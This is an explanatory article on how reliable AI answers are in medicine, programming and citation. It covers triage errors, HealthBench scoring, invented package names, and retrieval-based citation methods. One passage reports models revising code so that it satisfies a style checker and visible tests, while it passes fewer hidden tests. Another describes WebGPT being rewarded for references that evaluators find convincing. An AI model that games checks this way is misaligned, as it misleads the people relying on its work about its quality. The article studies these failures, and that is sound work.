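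ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of true emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some patients with failing breathing or diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two. It also did badly with non-urgent cases, apparently getting 35% right, so most of its errors there would have sent people for care they didn't need.

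The 16 versions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. According to the abstract, as reprinted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026), recommendations in borderline cases shifted when someone played down the symptoms, mostly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If 5% of recommendations would have shifted anyway, that ratio would raise the share to about 38%. The margin of error for the odds ratio is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6, which would correspond to a share between 16% and 66%.

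Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out meaningful effects. Messages directing suicidal users to crisis help appeared unpredictably, and more often when patients had described no specific method than when they had described one, even though a specific method usually signals greater danger.

The 52% is based on fewer than 960 separate cases, because each emergency appeared 16 times. If ChatGPT Health consistently misjudged one emergency, that would add 16 failures. Clinicians also wrote the cases, and real patients may leave out the symptom that matters. Trials with members of the public examine this problem.

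OpenAI has also released stronger models since this test, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so the 52% should not be quoted as a current rate. The same goes for the results for every model in the made-up-detail experiments. The new releases are weaker grounds for assuming that the problem has gone away, because ChatGPT Health was itself a new product from a leading company, already available to millions of people, when it missed these emergencies. Running the same test on its successors would show whether they catch them, and the cases are short enough to make the test easy to repeat.

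### HealthBench

OpenAI's own main test of medical answers is HealthBench, which it released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations, on topics from emergency referrals to global health, and 262 physicians wrote the marking criteria. Each criterion carries points, with negative points for harmful content. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score for the answer is

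score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Suppose a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever. The criteria might give 10 points for saying that the baby needs a doctor urgently, and 5 points each for explaining how to take a temperature, advising the parent to keep feeding the baby, and warning against aspirin. An answer that leaves out the need for a doctor but covers everything else scores 15/25, or 60%. If it also reassures the parent that waiting is fine, and the criteria deduct 8 points for that, the score falls to 28%. The first answer could lead to the baby's death, but its score of 60% barely reflects that danger.

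HealthBench has several versions, and the same model can look excellent or useless depending on which one a headline quotes. Hard is a set of difficult conversations. Consensus uses only criteria that at least two physicians have validated. OpenAI published these scores for some of its older models:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
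| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% | 91.8% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |

GPT-4o scored 88.7% on HealthBench Consensus, yet it elaborated on the invented detail in 53% of Omar and colleagues' cases. More recently, GPT-5.5 Instant reached 94.7%, according to LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus*. Scores this high leave little room to tell newer models apart, and I expect most of the remaining differences to be noise.

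The harder test now is HealthBench Professional, made up of 525 conversations with clinicians. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, reprints OpenAI's description of it. OpenAI chose the conversations from 15,079 candidates. It included about 3.5 times as many conversations that were difficult for its recent models as a random selection would have. In about a third of the 525 conversations, physicians were trying to make the model fail. OpenAI also had physicians write answers in their own specialties, with web access and no time limit.

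| System | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.8 or less |

The score for GPT-5.6 Sol is from LLM Reference in July 2026, and the others are from Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, as of May. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists Claude Fable 5 higher still, at 66.0, but LLM Reference warns that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores are not comparable. Choosing conversations that were difficult for OpenAI's models also puts those models at a disadvantage against their rivals.

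Even scores from one company need careful reading, because they can depend heavily on the setup. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test. There was also an 11-point gap between GPT-5.4 alone and the same model inside ChatGPT for Clinicians.

High scores are good evidence that models now write fuller and more useful answers than they did in 2024, and that physicians often rate these written answers above those of other physicians. They are much weaker evidence of safety, because a model that leaves minor points out of every answer can have the same average score as one that is nearly always excellent but occasionally lethal. A score of 60 on deliberately difficult conversations also doesn't mean that 40% of everyday answers are bad. A more useful measure of safety would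 be how often a model makes an error that could seriously injure someone when answering the questions people really ask.

### The bromide case

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), published in a journal of the American College of Physicians, describes a patient who poisoned himself after consulting ChatGPT. The 60-year-old man, who had no psychiatric history, came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid, saw and heard things that weren't there, and tried to leave, and the doctors had him held for psychiatric treatment. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, when the upper limit of normal is about 7.

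Once he had improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common sedative, and early twentieth-century doctors knew this kind of poisoning well. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what he asked, whether he mentioned food, or whether ChatGPT gave a warning that he ignored. Based on the dates, they think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which they think a doctor would have asked.

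Their test makes the man's account believable, but a model can answer the same question differently each time, and their wording may not have matched his. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning. ChatGPT may have recommended it as a substitute for table salt, or it may have given a correct answer about chemistry that he then applied to his food.

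## How reliable are model answers to programming questions?

A programmer can usually run the code that a model suggests. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, the program stops with an error message, and the programmer loses a minute or two. Many false facts in programming answers are therefore much easier to catch than false facts in medical ones. Others cause no error, and the code can run for months before anyone notices the mistake.

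### Which errors show up when the code runs

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. Python programmers install them from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. A package provides functions, and each function accepts certain arguments (the values and options in the brackets after its name). A model can invent a package, a function or an argument, or suggest a setting that worked only in another version.

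The made-up program below is meant to download a table of doses for calovane, the fictional drug from the first section. It uses Requests, a real package for fetching web pages. It contains all four of these faults, and line 4 also uses a real but unsafe option.

```python
import requests
import calovane_tools               # 1

session = requests.Session()
session.timeout = 10                # 2
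reply = session.get("https://example.org/doses",
                    retries=3,      # 3
                    verify=False)   # 4
doses = reply.to_json()             # 5
```

| Line | What is wrong | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The package does not exist | Python stops with an error |
| 2 | The setting comes from an old version | No error, and no time limit |
| 3 | `get` has no argument called `retries` | Python stops with an error |
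| 4 | The option turns off a security check | The program runs, perhaps with a warning |
| 5 | The real function is called `json` | Python stops with an error |

Python stops at the first error it reaches, so the programmer would find faults 1, 3 and 5 one at a time. If line 5 were in a part of the program that runs only when a server is down, its error wouldn't appear until then. A Java compiler checks the whole program before it runs. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a Java example in which a model called a nonexistent function, `setCubic`, instead of `checkIntervalContains`. The compiler would reject that call.

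Line 2 is harder to catch because the program would pass every test in which the server replied. In GitHub's *Setting session.timeout doesn't do anything*, a user complains that the setting no longer works and learns that the developers removed it in version 1.0. Python still accepts the line because it lets a program attach new values to an object, but Requests ignores this value. The Requests documentation on *Timeouts* warns that a request without a time limit may hang for minutes or more.

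Line 4 stops the program from checking that it has reached the genuine server. Requests' *Advanced Usage* says this may be useful during development, but warns that it lets an attacker intercept the connection. A model might suggest this option to get rid of an error message about a server's certificate, and the message would disappear.

The programmer Simon Willison argues in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025) that running code checks its facts with no extra effort, which isn't possible with prose. He thinks the real risk is mistakes the computer doesn't catch, like those in lines 2 and 4. He is right about invented functions and arguments. Invented packages are a partial exception, because somebody else can create a package with that name.

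### Invented packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript for *We Have a Package for You!*, which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. About half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. A model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. To find out which packages each sample needed, the researchers looked for install commands and asked the model that had written it. They compared the package names with lists from PyPI and npm.

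Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. Only 7% of the output contained install commands, so most of the names must have come from answers to the follow-up questions. Some of those packages may never have appeared in the code, so the rates are a poor guide to how often the code would fail.

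The researchers then took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and repeated each one ten times. The same invented name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

An invented package name that recurs in model answers is a security risk because a criminal can predict it and publish a harmful package under it. A programmer who later gets the same suggestion would install the criminal's code without seeing an error message. Looking the name up in the registry wouldn't help, since the package would now exist. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna et al., 2025) suggests comparing names with a list of the packages that existed before the model's training ended. A newer package deserves suspicion if the model suggested it from memory.

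Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models and measured the share of prompts that led to an invented package, so their rates aren't comparable with Spracklen and colleagues'. The average rate was 14.7% for JavaScript, 23.1% for Python and 24.7% for Rust, a less widely used language. Individual results ranged from 0.22% to 46.15%. Larger models tended to have lower rates, as did models with high scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. When a prompt asked for a package that didn't exist, the rate nearly doubled, although the team tried few such prompts.

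The most recent measurement comes from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). In April 2026, Churilov gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five newer models, which answered from memory. In November, he checked the names in their answers against the live registries.

| Model | Invented, Python | Invented, JavaScript | Invented, both | Answers with an invented name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
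| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. If we exclude those prompts, about 3.1% of its answers had an invented name, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

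Churilov concludes that these models are about as good as the best commercial models of 2024, and that open models have caught up. The first comparison is rough, because he took names from the code and didn't ask the models follow-up questions. The second is based on one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than the open models in the older study. None of the five models is among the leading models of December 2026, which may do better.

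An earlier version of his paper gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10%. The largest correction was for packages that Python code loads under a different name from the one in the registry. The code for PyYAML, for example, is `import yaml`, and the earlier version had counted many such correct lines as inventions. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a similar error. Its average rate for Python rises from 24.7% to 32.3% if modules that come with Python, and so need no package, are counted as invented.

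The five models Churilov tested had 104 invented package names in common, so one harmful package could reach users of several companies' models. Harmful packages under invented names still seem to be rare. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to reserve the names. But the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

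### The Stack Overflow study

Programming answers can go wrong in many ways besides invented names. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 (*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, 2023). They compared its answers with the accepted human ones and with documentation, and found that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information.

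Conceptual errors were the most common fault, appearing in 54% of the incorrect answers, and usually came from misunderstanding the question. Code errors appeared in 28% of the incorrect answers. Of these errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong or invented functions and packages, and 2% were faulty syntax. ChatGPT also did worse on questions posted after its release (58% incorrect, compared with 47% for older ones) and on questions with few views.

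Twelve programmers, most of them students, then judged some of the answers. They overlooked the errors 39% of the time, though they were allowed to run the code and search the web. They had only 20 minutes for about five questions each, which left little time for such checks.

The 52% error rate is out of date. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reports that by September 2026 the leading system solved 97% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had stopped using this test in February because its problems were increasingly turning up in training data. The test also measures repairs, not explanations, so the two percentages don't show how far the error rate has fallen. Many people now use coding agents, which run their own code and correct it when it fails, so users never see many of the errors.

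Human answers are an imperfect standard too. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that users had updated only 20.5% of obsolete answers. More than half of the obsolete answers were probably already out of date when users posted them.

### How much documentation and testing help

Models invent fewer packages when the prompt includes relevant information. When Spracklen and colleagues added up to five short statements about real packages to each prompt, the share of invented packages fell from 26.3% to 13.4% for CodeLlama and from 16.1% to 12.2% for DeepSeek Coder. Further training on correct examples cut DeepSeek Coder's rate to 2.7%, but the share of HumanEval exercises it solved fell from 51% to 25%. In the 2026 study of defences, retrieval reduced the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them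 very small.

Documentation also helps with functions that have changed, although models don't always follow it. For *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023. They asked 11 older models, including GPT-4o mini, to write a short program using each new or changed function.

| What the model had | Programs that tried to follow the change | Of those, programs that ran |
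| --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Description and full documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all programs that both followed the change and ran, which roughly doubled from 32% to 62%. When the models also reasoned first and then reviewed their own code, about 74% of the programs that followed the change ran. But for functions whose name, arguments or output had changed, documentation lowered the share of GPT-4o mini's programs that ran from 78% to 70%. The researchers tested only whether programs ran, so a program that ran could still give the wrong result.

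The models in that experiment reviewed their code by reading it. Running the code would give them error messages, a kind of external feedback they can't get by reading. Kadam cites a review by Kamoi and colleagues, who concluded that self-correction works well when a model has reliable external feedback.

A model can satisfy a check and still produce worse code. Kadam had models revise their programs to satisfy a tool that checks for poor style and other faults, and required each revision to pass visible tests. Even so, the share of programs that passed a larger, hidden set of tests fell by up to 9.9 percentage points on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval. The pass rate did not clearly fall on newer contest problems, so the size of the drop may be specific to HumanEval+.

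### Questions without a quick test

A programmer can try an answer on a copy of the program and go back to the old version if it fails. Patients can test medical advice only on themselves. The bromide patient in effect did this for three months, and it put him in hospital. Even a good outcome proves little, because many patients recover without treatment. A model's success with code that it can run is therefore weak evidence about its medical answers, and also about technical answers it gives from memory, such as those to AA-Omniscience's software questions.

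Security advice has a similar problem, because insecure code usually works. According to Kadam, the leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a test based on real software projects. In BaxBench, another test, attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs. Programmers can test for security holes, but they have to know which attacks to try. Kadam also cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

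Users may be unable to test code for rarely used hardware. In one prompt, Krishna and colleagues asked for code to draw a diagram on a Tektronix 4051, a desktop computer from the 1970s. Few people have one, and a model has probably seen little text about it. If the hardware controls a pump or a heater, a wrong setting could cause damage before any error message appears, so the user should check the setting in the manufacturer's manual before trying it.

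## How are models made to cite real sources?

Developers can have a program retrieve a pump's manual for the model to cite, instead of leaving users to look up the setting themselves. Getting the model to cite a real document is easier than making sure that the document supports the answer.

### The demand for sources

*Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021) proposed combining search engines with language models. Its example is a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. At the time, a search engine returned a list of web pages and left the reader to work out the answer, while a language model returned a fluent paragraph with no indication of where its claims came from. The proposed system would write a similar paragraph with references.

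They also suggested removing the search index, the table a search engine uses to find the documents that contain a word. A single model would learn the documents and their identifiers during training and produce both answers and references from memory. The demand for references caught on, but the best-known systems that followed all kept a search engine or an index. That was probably the better choice, because models often get identifiers such as DOIs wrong.

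Researchers also needed to define when a source supports a statement. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed that a statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". In their example, the passage says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to the passage, even though the listener has to work out his age. The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until it is clear who "he" was and what time the sentence refers to.

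Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not test whether the passage is true. They leave the quality of the source to other measures, so a statement that repeats a source's mistake still passes.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first systems trained to quote evidence. The researchers taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to use a simple web browser. The model received each page as text and gave commands such as searching, following a link, scrolling or saving a quote. It then wrote an answer from the question and the saved quotes. It learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model scored highest. Evaluators preferred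 its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

The main purpose of the quotes was to spare these evaluators from researching every claim themselves. Nakano and colleagues saw a drawback in training that rewards references evaluators find convincing, even if they give a one-sided picture of the evidence. WebGPT also tended to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether people who dream of something and make a wish will succeed, it answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought". The researchers warned that citations could make such answers look more authoritative than they were.

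*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that wrote an answer followed by a quote from a page found through Google. After brief training, the model quoted word for word about 75% of the time. To make sure that every quote was genuine, the system limited which tokens the model could choose while quoting, so that it could continue only with text from the page.

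Human raters judged GopherCite's answers plausible and supported by the quote for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. When it abstained on the third of questions where it was least sure, these shares rose to 90% and 80%. The remaining failures show that an exact quote doesn't guarantee a good answer. The quoted evidence could be wrong or misleading, and the paper notes that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". GopherCite also wrote its answer before the quote, so it was choosing evidence for a conclusion it had already reached.

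### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

Most systems that cite sources now follow the same basic procedure, and each step can fail. Suppose a woman who takes calovane, the fictional blood-pressure drug, asks, "Can I keep taking calovane now that I'm expecting?"

The program first needs a query. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google unchanged. Other systems have a model turn it into search terms, such as "calovane pregnancy safety", or write an imaginary passage to match against real ones. Rewriting helps with search tools that can't handle long questions, but a badly worded query can bias the results. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a text that named California as the top producer of peaches. A search for that sentence found an article that repeated the claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article reporting that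 South Carolina had overtaken California.

The program then ranks the documents. A word-based search scores each document by the query words it contains, usually giving rare words more weight. This works well for exact terms, such as a drug name or an error code. But the index stores words without their meanings, so a search for "pregnancy" can miss a leaflet that mentions only "gestation" unless the program adds synonyms.

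A vector search compares meanings instead. A model converts the query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers), and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the query vector q and the document vector d:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(d₁² + … + dₙ²))

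A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the query is (3, 4), the leaflet on gestation is (4, 3) and a calovane price list is (5, 0), then the leaflet scores 24/25 = 0.96 and the price list scores 15/25 = 0.60. The leaflet ranks higher even though it never uses the word "pregnancy".

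A high cosine usually means two texts are about the same subject, not that they agree. "Calovane is safe in pregnancy" and "Calovane is not safe in pregnancy" may have very similar vectors. A page about another blood-pressure drug in pregnancy could outrank one about calovane. Metzler and colleagues point out that vector search finds relevant documents that word search misses, but often returns more irrelevant ones. Many systems therefore use both vector and word search.

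Next, the program selects passages. Systems usually cut documents into short blocks, which can separate "Calovane is safe for most adults" from a following sentence that excludes pregnant women. Selecting too few passages can also leave out correct answers. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested models on ambiguous factual questions with several correct answers, and the five highest-ranked passages contained only 56.8% of those answers. But adding passages can confuse a model. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) found that a small Llama model gave better answers with ten passages than with five, and worse ones with more than ten.

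The model then writes the answer with the passages in its input, but it can still ignore them or add claims from memory. Irrelevant passages can even make an answer worse. Gao, Yen and colleagues found that such passages easily distracted ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. On questions that called for an explanation, it covered 18.6% of the expected points from memory but only 12.0% with five retrieved passages.

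Finally, the system attaches the citations. Usually the model writes a passage's number after a sentence, and ordinary code turns the number into a title and a link. The number can be wrong or missing even if the sentence is right. Early Llama models, for example, could copy facts from the passages but often failed to cite the right passage. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models still favour the documents that come first in their input. In some cases, the models also wrote one or two unsupported sentences before citing anything.

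### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues built ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. It divides an answer into statements, normally sentences, and calculates

citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that contribute support ÷ all citations

A statement is fully supported if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together imply all of it. A citation contributes support if its statement is fully supported and the citation is not "irrelevant". In ALCE, a citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the statement alone and the statement's other citations still support it without that passage.

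Passage 1 reports that calovane lowers blood pressure. According to passage 2, patients should take it once a day. Passage 3 gives a maximum dose of 20 mg. Passage 4 compares its effect in younger and older patients.

| Sentence | Passages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that contribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calovane lowers blood pressure. | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Patients take it once a day, up to a maximum of 20 mg. | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
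| It works better in women than in men. | 4 | No | 0 of 1 |
| Most patients see an effect within two weeks. | None | No | None |

Two of the four sentences are fully supported, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations contribute, so citation precision is 60%. In the second sentence, neither passage 2 nor passage 3 is enough alone, but the sentence needs both. Passage 1 adds nothing there, although it is the right source for the first sentence. Many studies combine the two measures into a single score, F1:

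F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

Here, F1 is about 55%.

Like the "According to P" test, these measures don't test whether the source is true. They also give no partial credit. Without passage 3, the second sentence would count as unsupported and passage 2 would get no credit, even though it supports half the sentence. An answer that copied a passage and cited it would score almost perfectly, so ALCE also measures correctness and fluency.

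ALCE decides whether passages support a statement by using a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 85% of decisions about recall and 78% of those about precision. That is accurate enough to rank systems, but not to settle whether a particular citation is sound. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites later work by Xu and colleagues, who argue that a yes-or-no verdict is a poor measure of citation quality and propose a finer scale. ALCE is still widely used, and nine studies had reused it by August 2025, according to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025).

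A system's score can also rise more than its citations improve. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the scoring program kept the one with the highest citation recall. Recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% by the program's measure, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% according to human judges. Nearly half of the apparent gain therefore came from choosing answers that the program scored too highly.

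### Three ways to attach a citation

The simplest method is to have the model cite passages as it writes. Given five passages and two worked examples, ChatGPT achieved a citation recall of 73.6% on the ambiguous factual questions and 51.1% on the questions that called for an explanation.

Another method is to write the answer first and then look for sources. When ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then cited the closest passage for each sentence, recall was only 26.7% and 15.5% on the same two sets. Many of the answers were correct, but no retrieved passage matched them closely enough. Metzler and colleagues had predicted this kind of mismatch when they compared citing during and after writing.

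RARR, a system from Google Research and two universities, improves on this by also revising the answer. A model writes questions that cover the claims in a text, and the program searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant extract. The model then compares the extract with the text and edits the text if they disagree. One worked example in the model's instructions starts with a claim that the nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes during sleep. The search finds an article that gives about two hours, and the model changes only the number.

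Human raters checked RARR's edits to text from two Google models. The share of sentences that the evidence fully supported rose from 35.4% to 43.4% for answers to factual questions, from 24.5% to 31.5% for explanations of reasoning, and from 13.2% to 28.3% for replies in a conversation. RARR preserved the original meaning at least 90% of the time. An older system, EFEC, reached 48.3% on the factual answers but preserved the meaning of only 16% of them, often because it cut a passage down to one sentence.

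Even after revision, most sentences lacked full support. RARR tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, since some of them need none, so it keeps hallucinations too. It can also introduce errors. Given a correct statement that the series *In the Heat of the Night* ran on NBC from 1988, it found a page about repeats on another channel, MeTV, and replaced NBC with MeTV. In another case, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

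The remaining method gives the software more control. The system numbers the passages or sentences in the supplied documents and lets the model cite only those numbers, or it allows only exact quotes, as GopherCite did. Some model providers offer developers such citation features. Code can then fetch the cited text directly, so the model can't garble it. But a strict rule can leave a system with nothing to cite. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* gave models up to three more attempts when a citation was invalid. On the ambiguous factual questions, these attempts failed about 40% of the time, possibly because the documents contained no sentence explicit enough to quote.

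| Method | What it guarantees about the source | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model cites while writing | Nothing, unless code checks the passage numbers | It cites the wrong passage or none |
| A second pass searches and revises | A search found the source | No source matches, or a misleading one spoils a true claim |
| The system ties the sentence to supplied text | The text exists and any quote is exact | The text doesn't support the sentence |

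A system can combine these methods, for example by letting the model cite numbered passages and then running a second pass to look for unsupported sentences.

### Training that rewards supported citations

Developers can also train models to cite better, but paying people to judge thousands of citations is expensive. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own probabilities to judge them instead. The model receives a long document with numbered sentences and writes an answer, citing sentence numbers for each statement. If a citation is good, removing the cited sentences from the document should make the statement much less likely, and keeping only those sentences should leave it about as likely as before.

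Let C be the whole document, E the cited sentences and r the statement. The two tests are

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

and their sum is the reward:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the model gives a statement a probability of 0.20 with the whole document, 0.15 with only the cited sentences and 0.01 with the cited sentences removed. In natural logarithms, the drop is 3.0, the hold is −0.3 and the reward is 2.7. If the model had cited irrelevant sentences, the probability might be 0.01 with only those sentences and 0.20 with them removed, and the reward would be −3.0.

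The system can use this reward to pick the best of ten possible citations for each statement. The researchers can also use it to train the model to prefer better citations, so that it produces them without generating ten each time. Because the better citations tended to be slightly longer, the model might have learned simply to cite more text. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training data.

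They started with LongCite-8B, a small model that other researchers had already trained to cite. Its average F1 on a test with long documents was 73.8%. Choosing the best of ten citations raised this to 77.5%, further training raised it to 77.9%, and doing both raised it to 79.1%. GPT-4o had scored 65.6% with only an instruction and an example, so a small model trained to cite could do better than a much larger one that was only prompted. But GPT-4o also did the grading, so these scores could have the same kind of errors as ALCE's.

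Menick and colleagues acknowledged that GopherCite's quotes need not have anything to do with why the model gave its answer. SelfCite addresses this gap with a reward that measures whether the model's statement depends on the cited text. However, a statement can depend on a text that doesn't support it. If a model turns "no more than 20 mg" into "at least 20 mg", the source sentence may be what makes the false statement likely, and the citation would get a high reward. If the model already learned a fact in training, removing the right source may hardly change the statement's probability, and a good citation would get little reward.

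Other training methods reward a model for finding the right paper. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a small open model to recover citations and raised its score by 10.4 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval of 6.4 to 14.5. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* cites a 2024 test by Press and colleagues in which language models identified the source of a claim at most 18.5% of the time, compared with 69.7% for people.

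### OpenScholar

OpenScholar, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that answers questions about scientific literature, combines most of these techniques. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. Its collection contains 45 million open-access papers, which the team divided into about 234 million passages of up to 250 words.

For each question, the system gathers candidates in three ways:

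1. A vector search finds the 100 closest passages in the collection.
2. A model turns the question into keywords and searches Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, keeping the ten most cited papers for each keyword.
3. A web search looks for papers on academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed.

A second ranking model, called a reranker, then reads the question together with each passage. This is slower than comparing vectors made separately, but it can detect how the words in the two texts relate. The system also gives some weight to a paper's citation count and allows at most three passages from any one paper.

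A language model uses the best passages, usually ten, to write a draft with citations. It then writes up to three suggestions for improving the draft, such as adding results from another type of experiment, and may search again before revising. Finally, it checks whether claims that need a source have one, and adds any missing citations. The team used this process to generate training examples for its own small model, OpenScholar-8B. When a model compared first drafts with final versions, it picked the first draft as better about 20% of the time.

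Asai and colleagues removed parts of OpenScholar to find out which ones mattered. The table shows citation F1 on 100 computer science questions for OpenScholar-8B and for the same system running on GPT-4o.

| Version | OpenScholar-8B | With GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete system | 47.9% | 39.5% |
| Without reranking | 28.2% | 22.9% |
| Without suggestions and revision | 50.2% | 31.0% |
| Without the final citation check | 44.0% | 30.6% |
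| Without special training | 42.3% | – |

Selecting the right passages mattered most. Revision helped GPT-4o a lot but slightly lowered the small model's score, perhaps because the small model had already learned to write good first drafts.

OpenScholar retrieves real papers and, as expected, invented none of its references. GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its references, according to Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), and 95% in biomedicine, according to the preprint's detailed results. GPT-4o had to answer these questions from memory, so the comparison shows the benefit of retrieval more than any particular strength of OpenScholar. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o invented only about 20% of its references when they asked it for literature reviews on mental disorders.

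The published study also reports that OpenScholar-8B scored 51.1% on correctness, compared with 45.0% for GPT-4o and 45.6% for PaperQA2, another research tool. Only 60% of the correctness score depended on whether an answer contained the points that experts had said it should. The other 40% was for qualities such as length, expertise and the use of citations, so a long, well-referenced answer could score higher without getting more facts right. GPT-4o is also long out of date, and the study doesn't show how OpenScholar would compare with the leading models of December 2026.

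University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that OpenScholar cited sources as accurately as human experts. This sounds more reassuring than its F1 of 47.9%. That automatic score is probably too harsh, because it counts a sentence as unsupported even if the citation in the next sentence covers it. Still, given the score, matching experts' accuracy doesn't imply that nearly every sentence has a sound citation.

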